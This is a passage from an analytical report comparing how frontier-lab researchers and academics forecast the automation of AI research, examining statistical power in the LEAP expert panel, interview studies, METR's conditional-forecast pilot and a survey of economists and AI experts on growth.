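Here n and m are the sizes of the two groups, and the square root is the standard error of delta when the groups do not differ. The multiplier of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. With 76 people in each group, the standard error is √(153 ÷ 17,328), or 0.094, and the smallest detectable delta is about 0.26. The figures below come from applying this textbook formula to LEAP's group sizes, not from Murphy and colleagues, and they ignore ties.

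| Comparison | Group sizes | Smallest delta with an 80% chance of detection | Share of pairings in which the higher group's member is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and computer science, all respondents | 76 and 76 | 0.26 | 63% |
| Industry and computer science, Wave 2 only | 57 and 63 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Staff of the five companies and professors | 20 and 41 | 0.44 | 72% |

The first row is too generous because not all 76 people in each category answered every wave. The last row comes closest to comparing lab staff with academics, but only a very large difference would be detectable there.

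The experts' median forecast for the share of working hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 18%, against 10% for the general public, with a delta of 0.29. If the 20 company employees and 41 professors had differed by as much, a test would have missed it more than half the time. Experts and superforecasters differed more on self-driving cars, with a delta of 0.37. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, against 8% for the median superforecaster. A test would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size between the employees and professors.

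The same arithmetic applies to dates. In the invented example of a residual gap, lab staff expected automated AI research six years earlier than academics did. If the dates within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, that gap corresponds to a delta of about 0.22. A test with 76 people in each group would detect it about two-thirds of the time, and a test with groups of 20 and 41 would detect it less than a third of the time.

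Combining lab staff with the rest of the industry makes a gap even harder to detect. If delta relative to the computer scientists were 0.44 for the 20 employees of the five companies and zero for the other 56 industry members, it would be only 0.12 for the whole industry category (0.44 × 20 ÷ 76). A test would detect a difference that small less than a quarter of the time. The published comparison could therefore show little sign of a large disagreement between the panel's members from frontier labs and those from universities.

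The result does count against a moderate gap on every forecast. The average delta between experts and the public was 0.16. If industry staff and computer scientists had differed by that much on all 68 forecasts, 22 to 27 of their comparisons would be expected to be significant, depending on how many people answered. Chance would produce another 17 among the other pairs, for a total of about 40 to 44, but Murphy and colleagues found 32. The expected total is rough because the comparisons overlap. Still, LEAP's result should somewhat surprise anyone who believes that the AI industry in general is much more bullish than computer scientists in general on every kind of question.

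### How close the questions come to AI research

The timing gap is based on 408 comparisons across 14 questions about specific topics, such as mathematics benchmarks, self-driving cars, drug sales, electricity consumption, private investment and AI companionship. None of the questions is about when AI will automate AI research.

Agreement about drugs and electricity is weak evidence of agreement about AI research, because a lab engineer and a computer science professor have no obvious reason to disagree about many such outcomes. Several experts who gave low forecasts for AI-discovered drugs, for instance, emphasised how long regulatory approval takes, and working at a frontier lab gives no special insight into that. Lab staff can, however, see how well AI agents run experiments on their lab's own models, so one might expect the two groups to disagree more about that.

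The institute moved closer to the subject in Wave 4, in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presented the wave as a way to elicit forecasts about AI improvements feeding back into AI development. But the results it highlighted concern indirect signs of that process:

| Question | Latest figure at the time | Median expert's forecast |
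|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | – | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
| Share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies with a year's experience or less | 7% | 7.8% by the end of 2040 |
| Value per employee at top AI companies | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

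The programming question is the most relevant, since writing code is a large part of AI research, although one of OpenAI's models reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The other questions are hard to interpret as views on automated research. Some forecasters expected AI to keep junior hiring low, while others pointed to the wider economy. Some explained high valuations and the data-centre boom as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring. Lab staff and academics could therefore agree on every figure in this table and still disagree about whether AI will take over research, or differ by decades on when.

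One question was closer still to automated AI research, though it covered companies in general. Experts forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such a company would presumably have automated much of its work, but it could be selling almost anything, and investors' enthusiasm could bring the date forward without any improvement in AI.

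Wave 8, in April and May 2026, produced the panel's most useful dates. Besides AGI, it asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR's time horizon benchmark. Such tasks are a real component of AI research, and the benchmark is a published, numerical test. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

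Experts put the eight-hour milestone 20 years before AGI, which they expect in 2050, and superforecasters put it 19 years before. The AGI dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so the true gaps are somewhat longer. Automated AI research probably falls between the two milestones, because it demands much more than isolated software tasks but doesn't require an AI system that could replace lawyers and accountants. The range is so wide that the panel's forecasts don't show whether its members would agree with the labs' dates or with much later ones. An academic who expects the software tasks in 2030 and AGI in 2050 might expect automated AI research in 2033 or in 2045.

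The Forecasting Research Institute reported these results for experts as a single group, so they do not show whether lab staff and academics gave different dates. Assuming AGI arrives this century, experts had given it a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Each date is the median of the experts' individual answers, so the 26 years between them reflect how uncertain a typical expert was. That range is much wider than the six-year gap in the invented example, so a real difference between the groups could be small compared with the range of dates each forecaster considers possible.

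The panel's forecasts also change over time. Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale from 5 to 10 where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters had expected slightly less progress than experts in the first three waves, but by Wave 8 they gave earlier dates for both the software tasks and AGI. In a study that surveyed lab staff in one season and academics in another, this kind of change could easily look like a difference between the groups.

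The next two waves moved away from AI research. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the following survey, which covered deaths from disease, life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction. Many of these questions are about what will happen if AI progress is slow or rapid. Neither summary reports results for industry staff and academics separately.

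### The dispute over the scenario question

The slow and rapid scenarios come from a first-wave question that drew more criticism than anything else in LEAP. It described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant but does not transform society. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

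Critics objected that even the slow scenario demanded considerable progress. With no lower option, people who expected AI to improve very little before 2030 had to give the same answer as those who expected a steady stream of better assistants. This could hide part of a gap between lab staff and academics, because the answers would not separate strong sceptics from mild ones.

They also objected that the 23% was a predicted share of panellists, not a probability. The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and that nearly everyone else will choose "moderate" would answer 23%, despite seeing almost no chance that the panel as a whole will judge progress to have been rapid. Another forecaster might see a 23% chance that all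 the panellists will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none will. This person would also answer 23%, but thinks the panel is much more likely to judge progress to have been rapid.

Most people's views would fall between those extremes. For example, a forecaster might see a 20% chance of a future in which 80% of panellists choose "rapid", and an 80% chance of one in which 9% do. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.09, which again comes to about 23%. That happens to be close to the forecaster's chance of rapid progress, but it need not be.

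The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and revised both the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The answer is therefore a probability, although it still depends on the opinions of future panellists.

The error has little effect on the comparison between expert categories. The scenario question is one of the 14, and Murphy and colleagues used only its rapid-scenario answers in that analysis, so the meaning of "slow" had at most an indirect effect. All the categories also answered the same question, so a difference between them would still reflect a difference in outlook, even if the number did not measure what the original text claimed. Comparing the answers with a lab leader's forecast is more misleading, because the question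 combines so many achievements. An engineer could expect fully automated AI research by 2030 and still give the rapid scenario a low figure because they expect no cure for cancer by then.

Good Judgment, which supplied LEAP's superforecasters, has a separate complaint about how the institute summarises its results. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that a blog post about Wave 5 left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the value of human forecasters, and that wave included a question about when AI would beat a forecasting benchmark. But the general advice to read the full question before quoting a LEAP figure is sound, as the 23% showed.

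### What a larger sample could add

Much of LEAP's difficulty comes from its small groups. The 2023 AI Impacts survey that Grace and colleagues analysed was far larger, with 1,714 answers on when machines would outperform people at every task. If a quarter of those respondents worked in industry, a comparison by employer could detect a delta of about 0.09, about a third of the smallest delta LEAP could detect between its industry and computer science categories. The survey also included questions about the full automation of "AI researcher" as an occupation, which is much closer to the timing gap than anything in LEAP's first three waves, although fewer people answered each occupation question.

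Such a comparison would group frontier labs under "industry" with every other company whose researchers publish at the leading conferences, and it would miss engineers at those labs who do not publish. The answers also predate most of the progress in AI agents that now shapes opinion on both sides.

Career stage also complicates the comparison. Murphy and colleagues note that respondents to an earlier edition of the AI Impacts survey had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and that these traits went with more optimistic views about when human-level AI would arrive. If lab staff are typically younger than professors, some of a gap between them could come from age or seniority rather than where they work. A fair comparison would match lab researchers and academics who are both, say, five years past a doctorate, but even LEAP's 20 lab employees and 41 professors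 are too few for that.

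## Interviews that gave lab and academic researchers the same terms

Field and colleagues asked lab and academic researchers about automated AI research, which LEAP's published comparison had not covered. They interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025, and gave everyone the same definitions of the main terms. The interviews showed a divide that LEAP's panel had not. Lab staff and academics described much the same route from coding assistants to autonomous research, but they disagreed about whether major obstacles block that route and whether progress would eventually become explosive.

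The interviewers never asked everyone for a date, or a probability by a date, for the same milestone, so their results don't show how much lab and academic researchers' forecasts still differ when both groups use the same definitions.

### Who took part and how their answers were coded

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 of them (14%) agreed to an interview. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. When asking for recommendations, the interviewers invited participants to name people who might disagree with them.

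Choosing interviewees this way brings out a wide range of arguments, but it is a poor way to judge how common each one is, because researchers who have published on recursive self-improvement are not typical academics and asking for people who disagree tends to bring in the extremes.

Seven participants were research scientists at frontier companies and four had left such companies. The nine academics were three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students, one of them in a neighbouring field. The remaining five were two scientists at large technology companies, a start-up founder and two researchers at nonprofits.

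Severin Field, the lead author, read the transcripts and identified the themes alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts that compare affiliations, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read each anonymised transcript separately and classify the participant's position. The published example prompt also included the participant's type of organisation. This is a weakness in a study that compares organisations, because assumptions about how professors or lab scientists think could affect how Claude classified ambiguous answers.

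Some of the paper's counts also vary. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expect AI companies to keep advanced research models increasingly to themselves, but the chart on this subject shows half of 20. The abstract's count may include people who expected a mixture of internal and public use. With a sample this small, a few ambiguous answers could change the result.

### Where the two groups agreed

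Seventeen participants described a similar sequence. AI first speeds up researchers' work, mainly by writing code, while people check the results. It then handles parts of a research project alone, though people still choose the direction. Finally, it runs complete research cycles, and people become the bottleneck.

Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling the good ones from the bad. A doctoral student said this might be so hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable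 ideas.

The evidence on whether a lack of ideas would hold AI back has changed since the interviews in 2025. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which AI models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Participants who thought ideas would be the obstacle might now give earlier dates for later stages of the sequence, though a sceptic could reply that the problem was well chosen and had a measurable result.

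The groups also overlapped in how seriously they took the subject. Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen participants were not academics, so at least four of the nine academics were among the 20.

### Where they disagreed

The groups differed most clearly on the path to automated AI research. Some participants thought steady improvement of existing methods would be enough, while others saw major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove.

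| Group | Interviewed | Gave a clear view of the path | How their views fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current lab researchers | 7 | 6 | Mostly a clear path |
| Former lab researchers | 4 | 4 | Mixed |
| Academics | 9 | 7 | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Others in industry and nonprofits | 5 | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

These add up to 22 people with a clear view. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later essay on the interviews, gives the total as 21, of whom 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

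The academics disagreed among themselves. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and described AI research as largely a huge search through possible design choices. A doctoral student thought current language models couldn't produce the kind of idea that changes a field. According to Field, the underlying dispute is whether such ideas differ in degree or in kind from what models already do. More training should eventually close a difference in degree, but if the difference is in kind, the trend could continue for years without producing an automated researcher.

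With six lab researchers and seven academics, only a very large difference would be statistically convincing. If all six lab researchers saw a clear path, the difference would be significant at the 5% level only when two or fewer of the seven academics agreed. If the split were five of six against three of seven, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 18% of the time. These splits are invented. The calculations are standard for small samples and assume random sampling, which the interviewers did not attempt.

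Interviewees also disagreed about explosive growth, but the split followed employer less closely. Field and colleagues report that academics were more sceptical of it, but 16 transcripts contain some scepticism on technical grounds, such as limited computing power or data. Even if those 16 included all nine academics and all five people in the "others" group, at least two must have come from current or former lab researchers. The count includes anyone who raised such a doubt, so it may include people who still thought explosive growth likely.

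### Why this does not give the residual gap

The interviewers deliberately used a loose definition, AI that can contribute meaningfully to frontier development, so participants could attach very different milestones to the same term. One professor suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. A nonprofit researcher wanted AI to make researchers ten times as productive, and several people suggested the point at which human researchers are no longer needed. A lab scientist saw a growing supply of labour with no sharp threshold.

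The paper's list of definitions describes an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth" in capabilities, while the interview script describes it as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". METR's time horizons already grow exponentially, so a participant could accept that this trend will continue without expecting an intelligence explosion in the script's sense.

The script included questions about how AI would accelerate research, what this would look like and which milestones would indicate it. It also included a question about whether participants had read *AI 2027*, and the interviewer summarised that scenario for anyone who hadn't, so a year came up in every interview that followed the script. But the script didn't include a question asking participants to give a year themselves.

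A few interviewees volunteered a timeline anyway. A lab researcher estimated that AI would need about five more doublings to reach a 40-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate, and assumed a doubling every four months, which would put the milestone in spring 2027. The doctoral student who doubted that current models could have field-changing ideas expected AI to find ways of making pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a language model) significantly more efficient within one or two years. That would be between autumn 2026 and autumn 2027. These two remarks concern different milestones and prove very little, but they show that someone can be sceptical about how AI works and still expect it to do a substantial piece of AI research soon.

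Later gatherings and statements haven't supplied the missing forecasts. A workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR 2026 was a technical meeting about how to design, evaluate and govern self-improving systems. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". This is evidence that many lab staff take the prospect seriously, but the statement gives no date or probability and has no matching statement from academics. Fist and colleagues' summary, that companies "are close to fully automating AI R&D", is stronger than the original because it drops "could" and adds "fully".

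### Earlier interviews about concrete research work

The research organisation Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). All eight expected engineering work, such as writing and debugging code, to drive the automation of AI research over the following five years, but they disagreed about how quickly this would happen.

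Two participants expected AI agents to turn plain-language descriptions into working code and experiments within five years, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between. OpenAI's research intern, announced two years later, already does much of what the two most optimistic participants expected by 2029, although people still often have to step in.

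Owen also showed participants concrete tasks. One was to replace a language model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another, with a version that needs less computation, called sparse attention, and then retrain and test the model. Another was to fix a difficult bug in code running on Nvidia chips. Six of the eight said that AI able to do such tasks alone would automate a substantial part of their work, and six doubted that AI would be able to do them alone soon.

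The main disagreement was about dates, even though everyone was discussing the same kind of work. If the same were true of lab staff and academics in general, much of the gap in their timelines would remain even with a shared definition. But the study does not report results by affiliation, and the concrete tasks left some differences in interpretation. Two participants who agreed on what the AI would have to do in the sparse-attention task disagreed about how much of AI research it represented. One thought AI that could do the task would automate 60% of their time, while the other thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

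For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former lab employees in March 2024 to imagine that AI had already automated their company, so the interviewees did not have to forecast when that would happen. In this scenario, each employee had 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much mental work. Computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

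The researchers then estimated how long it would take to make progress that normally takes a certain number of years. The table converts their answers into speed-ups.

| Researcher | 3 to 5 years of normal progress | 10 years | 30 to 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times as fast | 2 to 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress that soon slowed, while researcher 5 expected progress to keep accelerating. Researcher 5 estimated that the first three years' worth of progress would take one year and the next seven years' worth would take at most another year. Most of the five researchers saw the time and computing power needed to run experiments as the main constraint, but they disagreed about the extent to which better research could overcome it. One researcher estimated that preventing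 every bug would speed up experiments by 5%, and two others estimated a speedup of two to five times.

Forethought recruited the participants through its authors' professional networks and considered them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Even so, five people with lab experience gave very different answers about an identical scenario. The study included no academics, so it can't show whether they differ from lab researchers, but it does show that lab researchers can disagree widely even when "automated" is defined for them.

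### How the interviews and the panel could both be right

LEAP found almost no difference between industry staff and computer scientists, whereas Field and colleagues found a divide between frontier labs and universities. One explanation is that most of LEAP's industry members did not work at frontier labs. In the interviews, the five people from other companies and nonprofits mostly saw major obstacles, as several academics did, so grouping such people with frontier lab staff could hide the divide. The interviewers also looked for disagreement when recruiting, which probably exaggerated the divide.

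The difference in questions probably matters more. The interviewees largely agreed about the early stages, in which AI takes over more coding and routine research, and the panel's most closely related questions are about those stages. They disagreed about obstacles to full automation and about what would follow it, which LEAP's first three waves barely covered. Sorting interviewees into categories can also make a small difference look large. Suppose a lab engineer sees a 55% chance that current methods will be enough and a professor sees a 45% chance. An interviewer might put them in opposite camps, even though their forecasts are only ten percentage points apart.

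But precise questions can leave out the part people disagree about. One interviewee, a forecasting researcher, made a similar objection to red lines, which are capability limits that would trigger a response from governments or companies. The researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to capture.

Lab staff and academics could also give similar median dates while holding different theories of how AI progress works. An engineer might expect steady progress and put automated AI research in 2032, give or take three years. A professor might see a 50% chance that current methods will succeed by 2032, and otherwise expect to wait decades for a breakthrough. Both would have a median of 2032. The ranges that LEAP collects would show some such differences, but not a disagreement about what happens after the milestone in the question.

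*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, for people from frontier companies, academia, government and civil society. Participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently.

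In one model, AI automates a growing share of research, and each improvement helps to produce the next, so progress accelerates. In a variant, automation continues but yields too little new progress to sustain the acceleration. In another model, new kinds of human work appear as AI takes over the old ones, so people remain essential even if progress is very fast.

The remaining model applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a system gains when only some of its parts get faster:

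overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that share becomes. If AI does 80% of research work 100 times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole process would be only five times as fast. A lab engineer and a professor could therefore agree on the year in which AI will do 80% of the work and still disagree about whether it will make progress five times as fast or set off an explosion.

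Toner and colleagues do not say which participants held which view, so the workshop is not evidence that lab staff and academics disagree on this point. They also doubt that new data will settle the disagreement in advance, because each side can explain results that seem to contradict its view. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress might take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress might blame the software connecting the model to the computer. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see faster progress towards automating the rest, while those who expect slow progress think these tasks were just the easiest to specify and check.

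## Conditional forecasts and where the disagreement moves

Researchers can keep each side from explaining new data away by asking people beforehand how a particular result would change their views. They ask both groups how likely an outcome is, then how likely it would be if a defined capability had already arrived. If the groups give similar answers to the second question, they had mainly disagreed about whether or when the capability would arrive. If their answers still differ, or differ more, they disagree about what the capability would lead to.

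*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends structuring forecasts around conditional questions, and argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. Of the two most useful studies of this kind, one compared AI forecasting experts with superforecasters, and the other compared economists with people who work in AI companies and AI policy. Neither compared lab staff with academic AI researchers.

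### How one gap can have two explanations

Suppose an engineer and two professors forecast whether AI progress will become three times as fast by the end of 2032. They also forecast whether an AI system will pass the trial of month-long research projects by the end of 2030. All the numbers are invented.

| | Engineer | First professor | Second professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI passes the trial | 60% | 20% | 60% |
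| Chance of a tripling if it passes | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of a tripling if it doesn't | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall chance of a tripling | 32% | 14% | 14% |

The last row follows from the other three:

overall chance = chance of passing × chance if it passes + chance of not passing × chance if it doesn't

For the engineer, that is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Both professors are 18 percentage points below the engineer, but for different reasons. If all three assume that AI passes the trial, or learn that it has, the first professor's forecast matches the engineer's, while the gap between the engineer and the second professor grows to 30 points.

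People learn very little from a condition they already expect, so their forecasts will hardly change. A surprising condition can change their other assumptions as well. A professor who thinks current methods can't automate research has to imagine a world in which they did, or in which somebody found better ones, and may expect many other things to go faster in that world too. The gap between the two groups can therefore close partly because the sceptic has assumed the other side's general picture of AI for the forecast.

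The condition also determines which disagreement the method can locate. A study of when research will be automated should use a condition that comes earlier, such as AI completing eight-hour software tasks. Both studies below used AI's research ability as the condition and asked what would happen next.

### The METR pilot

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, which METR published in August 2025. The main question was whether AI progress, measured by "effective compute", would become three times as fast.

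Effective compute combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. The difference between two models is measured by how much more computing power a team with the older model's algorithms would have needed to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold.

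Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Matching six years of growth in two requires cubing the yearly growth factor. For example, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year.

This definition is precise about time but less so about performance. Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but that misses gains from the later stages of training that produce reasoning models. METR instead asked participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. The definition also doesn't require automation, so a huge increase in spending on chips could in principle satisfy it. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely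 to accelerate significantly, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human performance on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
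| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some were much more sceptical |

When forecasters assume that AI can compete with people on month-long projects, the gap shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing whether AI could do this would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. Almost all the movement came from the superforecasters, who apparently had doubted that AI could do this work so soon. Their median forecast was 8% without the assumption and 18% with it. A single person who held both forecasts could give the assumption at most a 44% chance of being true (8 ÷ 18).

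The experts' half-point rise is harder to interpret. They may already have been almost sure that AI would manage month-long projects, so assuming it gave them little reason to change their forecast. Or they may have thought that success on such projects would make little difference to the pace of progress. Their answer to the last question in the table suggests that they saw a large difference between doing a month-long project and replacing a researcher, because they expected a tripling only when they assumed the latter.

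In the pilot, the two groups nearly agreed about what would follow if AI performed well on long projects. They did not converge under the last condition, which is the closest to automated AI research, and some superforecasters still doubted that replacing researchers would triple the pace.

The RE-Bench question failed to separate the groups because many participants already expected AI to do that well by 2027, which made it a poor choice of condition, however exact its scoring. One participant pointed out that developers would train for the test, even unintentionally, and that a high score might not carry over to other work. Forecasters in general have predicted this benchmark well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts for 2025 with the results and judged the median "basically right" on RE-Bench.

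The deadline may also have lowered the forecasts. The last two-year period that can count runs from January 2027 to December 2028. If automation changed the pace only in July 2027, the remaining 18 months would need five and a half years' worth of progress, nearly four times the normal pace. Someone could be confident that automated research would triple the pace of progress and still give this question a low probability.

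Publications that cite the pilot tend to omit these details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives both starting medians correctly, but then says that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under the month-long condition, although the experts' estimate was already 20% and barely changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the 8–20% range as evidence for acceleration, next to a forecast by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to "autonomously build its own successor". His forecast is about a capability and the pilot's is about the speed of progress, so a person could hold both views without contradiction.

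AI is now much closer to the month-long condition than it was when the participants answered. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a 40-hour time horizon, which is about a quarter of a working month. The same model also beat humans 64% of the time at deciding what to do next in AI research, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But time horizons vary greatly with the type of project. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Redwood Research put the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. An AI system might therefore complete a month of easily checked engineering well before it can handle the open-ended research that the pilot's participants had to imagine.

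### Agreement on speed, disagreement about the effects

Participants in the pilot also estimated the probability of four extreme events, including unprecedented changes in the world's energy consumption (such as a doubling or halving within a year) and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

METR then asked both groups to assume a threefold and even a tenfold acceleration. Both groups' forecasts rose by similar proportions, but the gap did not close. As an invented example, if an assumption triples everyone's estimate, a superforecaster goes from 0.4% to 1.2% and an expert from 20% to 60%. The expert's figure is still 50 times the superforecaster's, while the difference has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 59. The conditional forecasts imply that the two groups disagree about what very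 fast AI progress would do to the world, and that settling how fast AI will progress would not resolve that disagreement.

Part of this disagreement may still be about definitions. In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI at all, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. A superforecaster who pictured faster chatbots and an expert who pictured AGI were answering different conditional questions, even though METR and its partners had defined the acceleration as carefully as they could. A follow-up would have to include AGI in the condition to separate these two explanations.

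The pilot's groups had only eight and ten people, for which the formula used for LEAP gives a smallest detectable delta of 0.79. A test would reliably detect a difference only if the member of the higher group gave the higher forecast in about nine out of ten pairings. METR calls the results suggestive and some of the medians fragile, because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

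Neither group represents lab staff or academics well. The organisers chose the experts for their experience in technical research or in forecasting AI. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done research in machine learning. The superforecasters were generalists. The finding that a gap can close under one condition and reopen under another is still relevant, and a survey of lab staff and academics would need to allow for it.

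### Economists and AI experts under the same scenarios

A larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), used the same method on economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff and 25 AI policy researchers between October 2025 and February 2026, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

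Participants considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030, similar to LEAP's. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI matched people on cost and reliability, but companies did not have to be using it.

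Each participant gave a probability for every scenario, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. The growth figures below are median forecasts of average annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) over 2045–2049, and the probabilities are averages.

| Scenario for 2030 | Probability, economists | Probability, AI experts | Growth, economists | Growth, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
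| Slow | 38.6% | 38.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 45.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 16.1% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| No assumption | – | – | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for AI progress but disagreed about economic growth, and they disagreed more the faster they assumed AI would progress. Their forecasts of annual growth differ by 0.6 percentage points in the slow scenario, 1.2 in the moderate and 1.8 in the rapid, compared with half a point when they assume no scenario. A gap of 1.8 points is the difference between, for example, an economy that grows 3.5% a year and doubles in about 20 years and one that grows 5.3% a year and doubles in about 13.

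A rough calculation with these figures shows that the difference in scenario probabilities contributes little to the disagreement about growth. Weighting the economists' growth forecasts by their own probabilities gives 2.6%, and weighting them by the AI experts' probabilities also gives 2.6%. Weighting the AI experts' growth forecasts by the economists' probabilities gives 3.6%. The calculation mixes averages with medians, so it shouldn't match either group's overall forecast exactly, but the contrast is large enough that the conclusion still holds.

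The AI experts' median forecast of 5.3% growth in the rapid scenario has a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 7.0%, which overlaps the interval of 3.0% to 4.0% for the economists' median. A quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more, and another quarter forecast 3.1% or less.

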